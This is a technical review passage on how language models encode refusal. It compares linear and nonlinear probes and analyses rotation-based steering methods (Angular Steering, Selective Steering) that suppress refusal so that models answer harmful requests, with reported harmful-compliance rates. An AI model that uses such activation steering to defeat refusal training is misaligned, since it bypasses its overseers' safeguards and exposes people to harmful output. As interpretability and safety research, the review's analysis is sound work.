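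Suppose activations have a single coordinate x, with harmful prompts at −2 and +2 and harmless ones at 0. No single threshold on x separates the two classes. If we add x² as a second coordinate, the harmful points move to (−2, 4) and (2, 4) and the harmless ones to (0, 0). The line x² = 2 then separates the classes. This line corresponds to two thresholds on x, at about −1.41 and +1.41.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a common nonlinear probe, gets the same result by computing several linear scores, replacing the negative ones with zero, and adding up the results with learned weights. Here the scores x − 1 and −x − 1 are enough because, with negative values replaced by zero, they add up to 1 at both harmful points and 0 at the harmless one.

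Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the x² idea to whole activations by adding products of coordinates to the score. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 16.8 million pairs of coordinates, so they wrote the quadratic term as a weighted sum of squares, λ₁(u₁·h)² + … + λ_R(u_R·h)², along a small number R of learned directions. They trained the linear part first and froze it, then trained the quadratic and higher terms in turn, so any gain over the linear part comes from these added terms.

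On WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples, this probe was up to 10% more accurate than the linear one and up to 6% more accurate than an MLP of the same size. The 10% figure is for particular categories of harmful prompt in some of the four models. The labels describe the prompt, not the model's reply, and two of the four models were base models, which have had no chat training and so were never trained to refuse. The result suggests some curvature in how models represent harmfulness, but it isn't direct evidence about refusal.

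### Why a flat boundary fits small datasets

In a plane, a straight line can separate the harmful points from the harmless ones among any three points that are not on one line, however they are labeled. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can do this for up to d + 1 points in general position, meaning with no coincidences such as three on a line. A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d entries of w and b. Requiring a score of +1 on every harmful prompt and −1 on every harmless one gives one equation per prompt. For d + 1 prompts in general position, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

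Beyond that point, the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can produce falls gradually. With 2(d + 1) points, it is still exactly half. For example, four points on a line have 16 labellings, and a single threshold can produce 8 of them.

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit up to 4,097 prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. The main analysis in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* used only 280 activations of that size. In such a dataset, only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative, because a linear probe can separate the training prompts perfectly whether or not the encoding is linear, and a nonlinear probe cannot improve on a perfect score.

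### Controls for surface cues and memorisation

Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the held-out prompts share superficial features with the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to detect malicious prompts had learned instruction patterns and trigger words. Classifiers based on n-grams, which are short sequences of words, did about as well without access to the model. The probes also performed poorly on data unlike their training set.

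Comparing probes with classifiers that use only the prompt's text shows how much the activations add. For refusals of factual questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared each linear probe with the best of four text-only classifiers. The probe was more accurate at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin of 2.2 points was within the variation between test sets, but it was 18 to 25 points on two other collections of questions. These margins are slightly inflated because the paper takes the best result from up to 29 layers for the probe but from only four classifiers for the baseline.

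Training a probe on random labels tests for memorisation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words, assigns each distinct word a random class and trains a second probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, and the linear separability gap is the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's. For example, a linear probe might score 90% on real labels and 60% on random ones, while an MLP scores 94% and 75%. The MLP is more accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is 19 points and the linear probe's is 30, so the gap is −11 points. A negative gap suggests that the MLP used its extra capacity to fit spurious patterns.

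This control works for words because the same word can appear in both the training and the test data. Most prompts appear only once, so a probe of any size trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on held-out prompts. An equivalent control for refusal would have to assign random labels to something that recurs, such as a prompt's topic or template.

The two probes also need comparable capacity. On 4,096-dimensional activations, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters, while an MLP with only eight hidden units has 32,785. Researchers can limit the effect of this difference by penalising large weights in both probes and tuning the penalty with equal care.

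### Predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) compared linear and nonlinear probes on labels taken from the models' replies. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open chat models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 prompts in total. Since 35 × 300 is 10,500, the other 300 may be the unmodified requests.

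A classifier judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. Every request is harmful, so a probe cannot succeed just by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is an advantage over most datasets in this field. The labels don't quite measure refusal, though, because a vague or incoherent reply also counts as a failed attack.

Each probe received the activation of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Kirch and colleagues trained logistic regression, a small transformer, and an MLP with eight hidden units. In the main version, they averaged the activations over all layers. They balanced each dataset so that half the attacks had succeeded, and set 20% aside for testing. Accuracy was above 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. The linear and nonlinear probes differed only modestly.

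Much of this accuracy may come from recognising the attack method. The training and test sets contained the same methods, and their success rates varied widely. On Ministral, the median success rate was 26% and the highest was over 90%. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, a classifier that can only tell the two methods apart can be right 90% of the time by always predicting success for the first and failure for the second.

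At least one dataset was also small relative to the number of activation dimensions. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,800 prompts succeeded, and a balanced training set can contain at most about 2,400 different prompts. That model's activations have 3,072 dimensions, so a hyperplane can fit any labelling of its training set.

Probes did much worse when an entire attack method was held out of training. Kirch and colleagues tested this with each of the ten most successful methods. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than random guessing. Results were consistently better only for Ministral, which has had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different, nonlinear features of the prompt. The test supports the claim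 that the features differ, but not that they are nonlinear, because linear and nonlinear probes both transferred poorly. If each attack worked along its own linear direction, a probe trained on some attacks would also fail on others.

The MLPs did transfer better between layers, with more of them keeping an accuracy above 80% on layers they weren't trained on. Kirch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MLPs capture richer features, but it could equally reflect how the encoding changes with depth.

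### Interventions guided by probes

The study's main argument for nonlinearity comes from steering. With the linear probe, Kirch and colleagues added or subtracted a fixed multiple of w at every token in a middle layer. With the nonlinear probes, they used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting each activation to bring the probe's score closer to a target. They chose settings that left scores on the MMLU knowledge test roughly unchanged, then gave the steered models 100 plain harmful requests. Steering with the MLP probe raised and lowered harmful compliance more than steering with the linear probe did. When used to strengthen refusal, it also outperformed a simple round of fine-tuning on the same data.

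The MLPs had evidently learned something that affects the models' behaviour, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature. The linear intervention moved every activation by the same amount, while the MLP intervention used gradient descent, which fitted the size of the change to each activation. The size can be fitted with a linear probe too. Its gradient always points along w, so adding (t − s)w/‖w‖² to an activation brings its score from s to a target t. Kirch and colleagues compared the MLP only with the fixed shift. They also searched 24 combinations of settings for the MLP in each direction, but only five strengths for the linear probe.

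*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found less difference between linear and nonlinear probes. It used probes that detect harmful replies as a training signal for the model. All the probes tested, including a set of 16 nonlinear probes used together, gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability. That experiment concerns harmful content rather than refusal. For refusal, the comparison by Kirch and colleagues may be the only published one that uses labels from the models' own answers.

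### How well linear probes do

Several studies have trained only linear probes on refusal, with good results. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* fitted logistic regression at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that separated harmless prompts the model refused from those it answered improved gradually and peaked in the middle layers. Another probe that separated refusals of harmless prompts from refusals of harmful ones was almost perfect from the first layer.

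The researchers warn that the almost perfect result may reflect surface differences, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different words. In support of this, another probe identified the task in the prompt, such as translation, with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth, so wording alone provides a lot of information in the early layers. The first probe's gradual improvement is harder to explain by wording, but always guessing "answered" would be right 77% of the time, since 157 prompts were answered and 48 were refused.

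In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), a linear probe reached 89% test accuracy on a larger dataset of 5,234 replies, 52% of them refusals. The prompts included harmless ones that models tend to refuse, so recognising harm would not have been enough to predict refusal. However, the researchers took the activations at the end of the model's chain of thought, when the model may already have written that it would refuse.

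Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, trained linear probes at every layer as proxies for a model's decision to refuse. They used both harmful and harmless prompts, so the probes could have relied on harmfulness. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) held harmfulness fixed by using 70 harmful prompts, some of which a model refused and some of which it answered. A linear probe scored 0.85, which was 0.12 above the best difference in means. The paper takes that gain as evidence that the decision to refuse is multidimensional. But the probe, a logistic regression, also scores activations along a single direction, so the gain may only mean that the difference in means was not the best direction.

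A linear probe can separate refusals of factual questions from wrong answers with very little information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reduced Qwen3 1.7B's activations at one layer to their first two principal components. A linear probe on those two components told refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer".

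Linear probes predict refusal well, and part of their success remains after controlling for wording and harmfulness. These results don't show whether a nonlinear probe would do better, because the researchers did not fit one to the same refusal data. The linear probes' remaining errors could come from a curved boundary, noisy labels, or prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer.

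### Directions that predict and directions that steer

A direction can predict refusal accurately without being a good direction to steer along. Suppose every activation has two coordinates, (r + n, n), where r is +1 if the model is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to answer, and n is variation unrelated to refusal, such as the topic. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly r, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe direction. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference in means is (2, 0). The probe uses the second coordinate only to cancel n, but steering along (1, −1) would change that coordinate, and so the topic, as much as it changes the first.

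Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions between these two extremes. Each is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. In the example above, the direction is (1 + λ, −1), which is close to the perfect probe when λ is near zero and approaches the direction of the difference in means as λ grows.

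They tested truthfulness and sentiment, not refusal, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To compare directions fairly, they measured each one's steering effect at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. When they also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. It also held for steering by rotation in the four cases where rotation could disturb predictions by the same amount.

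Each probe's score is the chance that a random example with the concept outscores a random one without it. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, so how much steering effect is lost by reusing a probe direction depends on the concept.

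Their closest concept to refusal was "unknown", which mainly separated factual questions a model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. Steering along the best probe direction produced less abstention than steering along the difference in means in Llama, but about as much in Qwen and Gemma. The gap between probing and steering may therefore be smaller for refusal than for truthfulness.

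An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about refusal, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. A probe direction can also steer badly even when the encoding is entirely linear, as in the two-coordinate example. This further weakens the case for nonlinearity made by Kirch and colleagues, because their linear intervention used a trained probe's weight vector. The difference in means might have been a stronger linear baseline to compare with the MLP.

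Several different directions can also have a similar effect on behaviour. In Qwen3 1.7B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* derived three directions for refusing factual questions, one from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many separate features) and one by direct optimisation. The directions were 50° to 81° apart, but pushing activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal. Only about a third of these replies were real refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing any activations produced the same share of real refusals, so all three directions seem to act mainly on how the reply begins.

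## Steering by rotation in a fixed plane

Addition and ablation both act along a single direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) instead rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane, using the angle to control how readily the model refuses. The rotated activations travel along arcs, but the plane is flat, and a linear account of refusal predicts most of what Vu and Nguyen found. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that refusal has a curved encoding.

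### Why normalisation favours direction over length

The attention and MLP parts of each layer take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square, √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The division removes differences in length and keeps only the direction. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have root mean squares of 3.54 and 7.07, so the division turns both into (0.85, 1.13).

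Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering should control direction. They also point out that activation norms grow steeply with depth, so adding the same vector has less effect in later layers. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 20 turns it by 27°, but the same addition turns an activation of length 200 by only 3°. Steering by addition at many layers may therefore require a different strength at each one, whereas a given angle is the same change in direction at every layer.

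An activation's length still has some influence, because RMSNorm does not change the residual stream itself, and a longer activation turns less when a layer adds its contribution. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that direction carries nearly all the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but that length affects how fluent steered text is.

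Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copy just before it enters attention or the MLP. The copy is not normalised again before that step, so any change in its length would directly affect the computation. Keeping the norm constant therefore matters more here than it would just before an RMSNorm.

### Building the steering plane

To build the plane, Vu and Nguyen record the activation of the last input token after each RMSNorm, which gives two recording points per layer, or 56 in a model with 28 layers. At each point they compute the difference between the mean activations for 416 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 512 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each difference is a candidate for the refusal direction d. They choose the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scale it to length one, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by its effect on refusal. Vu and Nguyen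 acknowledge that choosing by hand might steer better, but they wanted an automatic procedure.

The second axis comes from PCA on the candidate directions, not on the activations of individual prompts. Its first principal component p is the direction along which the candidates vary most from one recording point to another. The two axes of the plane are then

b₁ = d

b₂ = (p − (p·b₁)b₁) / ‖p − (p·b₁)b₁‖

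Subtracting the part of p that lies along b₁ leaves a vector at right angles to b₁, and dividing that vector by its length gives the unit vector b₂.

Suppose a model has three candidates of equal length, at 0°, 30° and 60° in a plane. The middle one has an average cosine of 0.91 with the set, against 0.79 for each of the others, so it becomes b₁. The candidates vary most at right angles to b₁, along the line from the 0° candidate to the 60° one, so that direction becomes b₂. The steering plane therefore contains a typical refusal direction and the main direction in which the candidates change with depth. Vu and Nguyen found that the candidates in Qwen2.5 7B move smoothly across the plane from layer to layer.

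One reason given for using the same plane at every layer is earlier work suggesting that feature directions don't depend on the layer. If that were exactly true, the candidate directions would all be the same, and the second axis would capture only noise. A fixed plane makes more sense if the direction changes gradually across layers and mostly within two dimensions.

### Rotating by an offset and to a target

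Every activation h has a part inside the plane, with coordinates c₁ = b₁·h and c₂ = b₂·h, and a part at right angles to it. Rotation by a fixed offset φ leaves the outside part alone and changes the coordinates to

c₁′ = c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ

c₂′ = c₁ sin φ + c₂ cos φ

For the whole activation, the rotation matrix is

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + B R_φ Bᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, B has b₁ and b₂ as its columns, and R_φ is the ordinary two-by-two rotation matrix. The expression I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) keeps the outside part, and B R_φ Bᵀ turns the part inside the plane.

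In their experiments, Vu and Nguyen instead turn activations to a target angle θ, measured from the refusal direction. If p_h = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ is the part of h inside the plane, the steered activation is

h′ = h − p_h + ‖p_h‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

Steering by rotation replaces the part of the activation inside the plane with a vector of the same length at angle θ. This vector points along the refusal direction when θ is 0° and the opposite way when θ is 180°.

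For example, an activation with plane coordinates (3, 4) and a component of 12 outside the plane has norm √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The part inside the plane has length 5 and lies at about 53°. The table compares rotation to 90° with ablation.

| Operation | Result | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 12) | 13 |
| Rotation to 90° in the steering plane | (0, 5, 12) | 13 |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | (0, 4, 12) | 12.65 |
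| Ablation, then rescaling to the original norm | (0, 4.11, 12.33) | 13 |

All three operations set the component along the refusal direction to zero. Ablation discards the component's original value of 3, while rotation moves that length onto the second axis.

Vu and Nguyen describe addition and ablation as special cases of rotation, which is correct in the plane that contains both h and d if the norm stays fixed. In that plane, addition turns an activation towards or away from d by less than 180°, and ablation turns it to 90° from d. The equivalence fails in the fixed steering plane, where rotation and rescaled ablation give different results.

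Rotation by a fixed offset is a linear map, since it multiplies every activation by the same matrix. Rotation to a target angle is nonlinear, because the amount of turning depends on the activation's starting angle. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, so a target of 90° sends both to (0, 5), and the results add up to (0, 10). But adding the activations first gives (7, 1), which has length 7.07 and goes to (0, 7.07). A linear map would give the same answer in either order, as an offset of 90° does, giving (−1, 7) both times.

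Rotating activations to the same target angle also discards information, because the angle no longer distinguishes a harmful prompt from a harmless one. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that such rotation suits all-or-nothing behaviours such as refusal better than graded ones. It reports an average effect of only 2.2 percentage points on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The effect may also have been weak because the paper steered at a single layer, whereas Vu and Nguyen steer throughout the model.

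Adaptive Angular Steering adds a gate, so that it rotates an activation only when h·d is positive. In the normalised activations, harmful prompts on average have a positive component along the refusal direction and harmless prompts a negative one. The gate therefore leaves the activations of most harmless prompts unchanged, but it switches abruptly at zero. With a target of 180°, an activation at (0.1, 5) moves to (−5, 0) while one at (−0.1, 5) does not move, so two activations that started 0.2 apart end up 7 apart. Other steering methods use different gates, some of which depend on the content of the prompt.

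### Refusal around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive variant on Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They tried target angles every 10° around the circle, using 104 harmful AdvBench prompts that they had not used to build the plane. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and used Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier to detect harmful replies. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals, tactful deflections, reluctant answers and direct answers.

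In all six models, one arc of the circle produced many refusals and few harmful replies, and the opposite arc produced the reverse. The effect was strongest near the middle of each arc. As the angle moved away from the refusal arc, five models went from refusing to deflecting and then to answering. Gemma showed the same trend, but much more weakly.

A purely linear mechanism would also produce opposite arcs. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−3z)), where z is the activation's component along the refusal direction, and the part of the activation inside the plane has length one. Rotating that part to angle θ sets z to cos θ. The probability is then 95% at 0°, 50% at 90°, 5% at 180° and 50% at 270°. Refusal falls and recovers because the activation moves away from the refusal direction and then back towards it.

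The experiment gives better evidence that rotation can lower refusal than that it can raise it. All 104 prompts were harmful, and the unsteered models already refused 79% to 100% of them. Showing that rotation induces refusal would require harmless prompts, but the adaptive gate leaves most of those unsteered.

Rotating in planes built the same way from contrasting emotional examples also moved the tone of replies between happiness and sadness, and between anger and calm.

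### Controls with random planes

As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane defined by two random directions. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5 3B, refusal changed erratically and many replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

The random-plane control is less demanding than it appears, because a random plane contains very little of an activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it contains on average 2/4,096 of the squared norm, or about 2% of the length, so even a half turn would move the activation by less than 5% of its norm. The refusal plane probably contains much more, so the two rotations change the activation by different amounts as well as in different directions. A stricter control would use an unrelated plane that contains a similar share of the activation.

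Vu and Nguyen also paired the refusal direction with one random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, although Qwen2.5 7B still responded well. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect remained clear, but the range of angles at which the model refused shifted.

These results suggest that the second axis matters, but the length of the activation's projection onto the plane may again explain part of the effect. Suppose an activation has coordinates (3, 4) in the plane, and replacing the second axis with a random one changes them to (3, 0.1). The projection's length falls from 5 to about 3. Rotating it to 180° then gives a component of about −3 along the refusal direction instead of −5, so steering would weaken even if the model used only that direction.

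### Damage to smaller models

Vu and Nguyen tested general ability on six benchmarks of 100 examples each, covering subjects such as science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. With adaptive steering, accuracy mostly stayed close to normal around the whole circle. The main exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores dropped over an arc covering a third of the circle. Some of that loss on the mathematics test came from correct answers in the wrong format.

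Without the gate, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text over a wide arc. Llama 3.2 3B mixed in refusal phrases from several languages, and Qwen2.5 3B mostly used Chinese ones, although all the prompts were in English. Vu and Nguyen measured perplexity with the unsteered model and found that it was well above normal for Qwen's text over more than half the circle. Adaptive steering kept perplexity lower and more stable.

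They attribute the damage to interference between features. A smaller model has fewer dimensions to store features in, so the steering plane is more likely to contain something unrelated to refusal. This explanation is plausible and fits the sharp drop in Qwen2.5 3B over one arc, but they did not identify the interfering features.

Perplexity also fell below normal in the complying arc. Vu and Nguyen take this to mean that the model still assigns harmful answers a higher probability than refusals, and that safety training hides those answers without removing them. However, low perplexity does not always mean good text, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

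### Rotation compared with addition and ablation

Vu and Nguyen compared rotation with addition and ablation in the plane that contains h and d. They tuned the angle for rotation and the strengths for addition, and applied every method at all layers. The table shows the percentage of replies that the HarmBench classifier classified as harmful.

| Model | No steering | Adaptive rotation | Addition | Ablation |
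|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.9 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |

On this measure, rotation and well-tuned addition scored the same in every model, so the comparison does not support a curved encoding. Rotation is still easier to tune, because it needs one angle within a limited range, while addition may need a separate, unbounded strength for each layer.

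Ablation did much worse than in Arditi and colleagues' experiments on earlier Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it left the scores unchanged. The difference may arise because Vu and Nguyen chose the direction by its similarity to other candidates rather than by its effect on refusal, or because they worked on normalised activations. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of plane strongly affected text quality. For Gemma, rotating in the plane of h and d gave an average perplexity of 8.3 and a maximum of 35. Rotating in the fixed plane gave an average of 2.2, the same as without steering. Benchmark scores also fell sharply with rotation in the plane of h and d, except near 90°.

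Vu and Nguyen explain that using the plane of the activation h and the refusal direction d brings unrelated features into the plane through h. This plane contains the entire activation, so turning (3, 4, 12) to 0° within it gives (13, 0, 0), which erases everything except the component along the refusal direction. Turning it to 0° in the fixed plane gives (5, 0, 12), which keeps the component outside that plane. Methods that rotate activations towards a direction on a sphere also work in the plane of h and d, so they have to limit how far they turn.

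Rotation in the plane of h and d affected Gemma strongly, so its weak response to rotation in the fixed plane seems to come from the choice of plane rather than a general resistance to rotation. The fixed plane may miss much of what determines whether Gemma refuses.

### Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the same kind of plane but rotate activations only at certain layers. At each layer, they project the average harmful and average harmless activations onto the refusal direction, and they steer the layer only if the two projections have opposite signs. They rotate every activation at those layers by the same offset, without a gate.

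Dang and Ngo describe these layers as the ones that discriminate between the classes, but the rule also depends on where zero lies. It would select a layer with average projections of 2 (harmful) and −2 (harmless) and reject one with 12 and 5, where the classes are further apart. The rule still suits rotation, which turns activations around the origin. A half turn changes 2 to −2, which matches the harmless average in the first layer, but it changes 12 to −12, which is far from the harmless average of 5 in the second.

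The tests covered eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, and used the same split of 416 and 104 harmful prompts. At each method's best angle, Selective Steering had the highest or joint highest HarmBench score in every model. Its lead over adaptive rotation was at most 3 percentage points in five models, 9 points in Gemma 2 2B, 14 in Qwen2.5 3B and 35 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

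The paper's headline claim of a 5.5-fold improvement comes from Qwen2.5 1.5B, where Selective Steering scored 74% and rotation without a gate scored 13%. Adaptive rotation scored 39% on that model, so Selective Steering's improvement over this stronger baseline is a little less than twofold.

Addition has exactly the same HarmBench scores as ungated rotation in all eight models. The accompanying code, knoveleng's *Selective Steering*, implements addition as a special case of rotation, so the two rows probably report the same operation. The comparison therefore does not show how addition would perform if it were tuned separately.

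The improvement in text quality is more convincing. Perplexity under Selective Steering never crossed the threshold that Dang and Ngo set for unstable text, at any angle in any model, while the other rotation methods often crossed it. On a set of 100 school mathematics questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 70% without steering, 69% with Selective Steering and 8% with adaptive rotation. Scores on four other benchmarks also stayed close to normal under Selective Steering.

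Some repetition remained under Selective Steering. In Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of four-item sequences in the text repeated earlier ones, though the rate varied widely between angles. The figure was 51% for adaptive rotation and 0.2% for ablation.

The two papers disagree about Gemma 2 9B. Vu and Nguyen found that adaptive rotation barely changed its perplexity, and they report that all their 7- to 14-billion-parameter models produced coherent text even without the gate. Dang and Ngo found heavy repetition with the gate and complete collapse without it, with zero scores on all five benchmarks. Gemma 2 has extra normalisation layers after attention and the MLP, so a difference in where the two implementations intervene could explain the conflicting results, but neither paper establishes this.

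The collapsed Gemma models also show why refusal counts can mislead. Their replies contained no stock refusal phrases, and PolyGuard, a safety classifier, flagged every reply as harmful. But HarmBench classified none of them as harmful, because the text was mostly repetition. Dang and Ngo inspected the replies and found that PolyGuard tends to flag incoherent text as unsafe.

Dang and Ngo tested the layer rule by applying the same rotation to different sets of layers in three models. In Qwen2.5 3B, the HarmBench score was 85% for the selected layers, 55% for all layers, and zero for the first half, the second half or a random half. Gemma 2 9B scored 68% with the selected layers, 28% with all layers and 24% with the second half. The comparison favours the selected layers because they used the angle that worked best for those layers, and other sets might perform better at a different angle.

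### The dispute over the norm

The Angular Steering formula that Vu and Nguyen published preserves the norm, although Dang and Ngo claim that the method does not and that this explains its poor results on small models. The part outside the plane, q, stays unchanged and at right angles to the part inside. The new part inside the plane has the same length as the old one, since b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ is a unit vector when the two axes are orthonormal. The squared norm is therefore ‖q‖² + ‖p_h‖² both before and after steering.

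Dang and Ngo begin their proof by setting θ to 0° in the target-angle formula. They treat this as the identity operation, which should leave the activation unchanged, and then show that the activation changes unless its part inside the plane already points along b₁. The calculation is correct, but a target of 0° rotates that part to the refusal direction rather than by zero degrees.

The final step of Dang and Ngo's proof that Angular Steering changes the norm infers ‖h′‖ ≠ ‖h‖ from h′ ≠ h. This does not follow, because a vector can change without changing its length. For example, Angular Steering with a target of 0° turns the activation (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12), and both have norm 13. Dang and Ngo also give a sound proof that their own rotation preserves the norm, but Angular Steering preserves it too. *ORBIT* (2026), which extends rotation to larger subspaces for several traits, also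 describes Angular Steering as norm-preserving.

Dang and Ngo support their claim with an experiment that applies both formulas to the same layers with the same θ. HarmBench scores were 3% or lower in all three models with the target-angle formula and ranged from 68% to 85% with the offset formula. They attribute this difference to the norm.

But θ has a different meaning in each formula. For an activation that starts at 53°, setting θ to 90° gives a final angle of 90° with the target formula and 143° with the offset formula. Dang and Ngo chose the θ that worked best as an offset, and there is no reason to expect the same value to work best as a target. With the target formula, the models still refused 97–98% of the prompts, as they would if the rotation had placed activations on the refusing side of the circle.

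Their main results are also evidence against an inherent flaw in the formula. Adaptive Angular Steering uses the same formula, and at its best angle it scored 70% on Qwen2.5 3B and 67% on Gemma 2 9B. A fair test would try each formula at the same layers across the full range of angles and measure the norm before and after rotation. Until then, the choice of layers better explains Selective Steering's advantage, because Dang and Ngo varied the layers while keeping the rotation formula the same.

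### What successful rotation reveals about geometry

The steering plane describes how the difference in means changes with depth. Its second axis comes from PCA on one candidate direction per recording point, so it contains no information about whether the prompts at any one layer form a curved cluster. A model with flat clusters at every layer could produce the same plane.

Changes in the refusal direction across layers could make a plane useful even if every layer encodes refusal linearly. Suppose the refusal direction at one layer lies at 30° in the plane, and an activation has coordinates (3, 4). Ablating the direction at 0° leaves (0, 4), which still has a component of 2 along that layer's refusal direction. Rotating the activation to 180° instead gives (−5, 0), which has a component of about −4.3. One target angle can therefore push activations away from refusal at several layers whose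 refusal directions differ moderately.

It is less certain whether this matters for behaviour, because Wollschläger and colleagues gained nothing from ablating directions from several layers instead of one. In Vu and Nguyen's own comparison, addition also matched rotation without using the second axis.

A more direct test would compare angles on opposite sides of the refusal direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that different angles can have the same cosine. For example, rotating to 60° or 300° gives the same component along the refusal direction, half the activation's length within the plane, but the components along the second axis have opposite signs. If refusal depended only on the component along the refusal direction at every layer, both targets should produce the same refusal rate. A consistent difference would show that the second axis affects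 refusal, which is evidence for a second dimension but not for curvature.

The results for Selective Steering further weaken the case that models encode refusal nonlinearly. The method applies the same linear map to every activation at a chosen layer, yet in Dang and Ngo's experiments it lowered refusal at least as well as Adaptive Angular Steering, which combines a nonlinear rotation with a gate.

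## Rotation on a sphere and the role of the norm

Angular Steering rotates every activation within the same fixed plane. Spherical methods instead rotate each activation part of the way toward the steering direction, within the plane that contains both. Dividing a vector by its length puts it on a sphere of radius one whatever it encodes, so the use of a sphere in these methods is not evidence that refusal has a curved encoding. But the methods do let researchers ask whether steering works by changing an activation's direction or its length.

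### Length, alignment and remainder

Aparin and Gaintseva describe an activation h relative to a unit direction s by three quantities. The norm is r = ‖h‖. The alignment is c = (s·h)/r, the cosine of the angle between h and s. The remainder v is the part of the activation's direction at right angles to s, rescaled to length one. Together they give back the activation:

h = r(cs + √(1−c²) v)

Suppose the aim is to change the alignment to γ and keep the norm at r. Every vector that meets both conditions has the form r(γs + √(1−γ²) w), where w is a unit vector at right angles to s. Its cosine with the original activation is cγ + √(1−c²)√(1−γ²)(v·w), which is largest when w = v. The smallest turn that reaches the target is therefore

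y = r(γs + √(1−γ²) v)

The spherical update moves the activation along a great circle, the shortest path on a sphere, and leaves the direction of the remainder unchanged.

Addition also stays in the plane of h and s, since h + αs changes only the part along s. It reaches alignment γ when

α = r(γ√(1−c²)/√(1−γ²) − c)

and the norm then becomes r√(1−c²)/√(1−γ²). For example, take r = 10, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

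| Activation | Part along s | Part along v | Angle from s | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9.95 | 84° | 10 |
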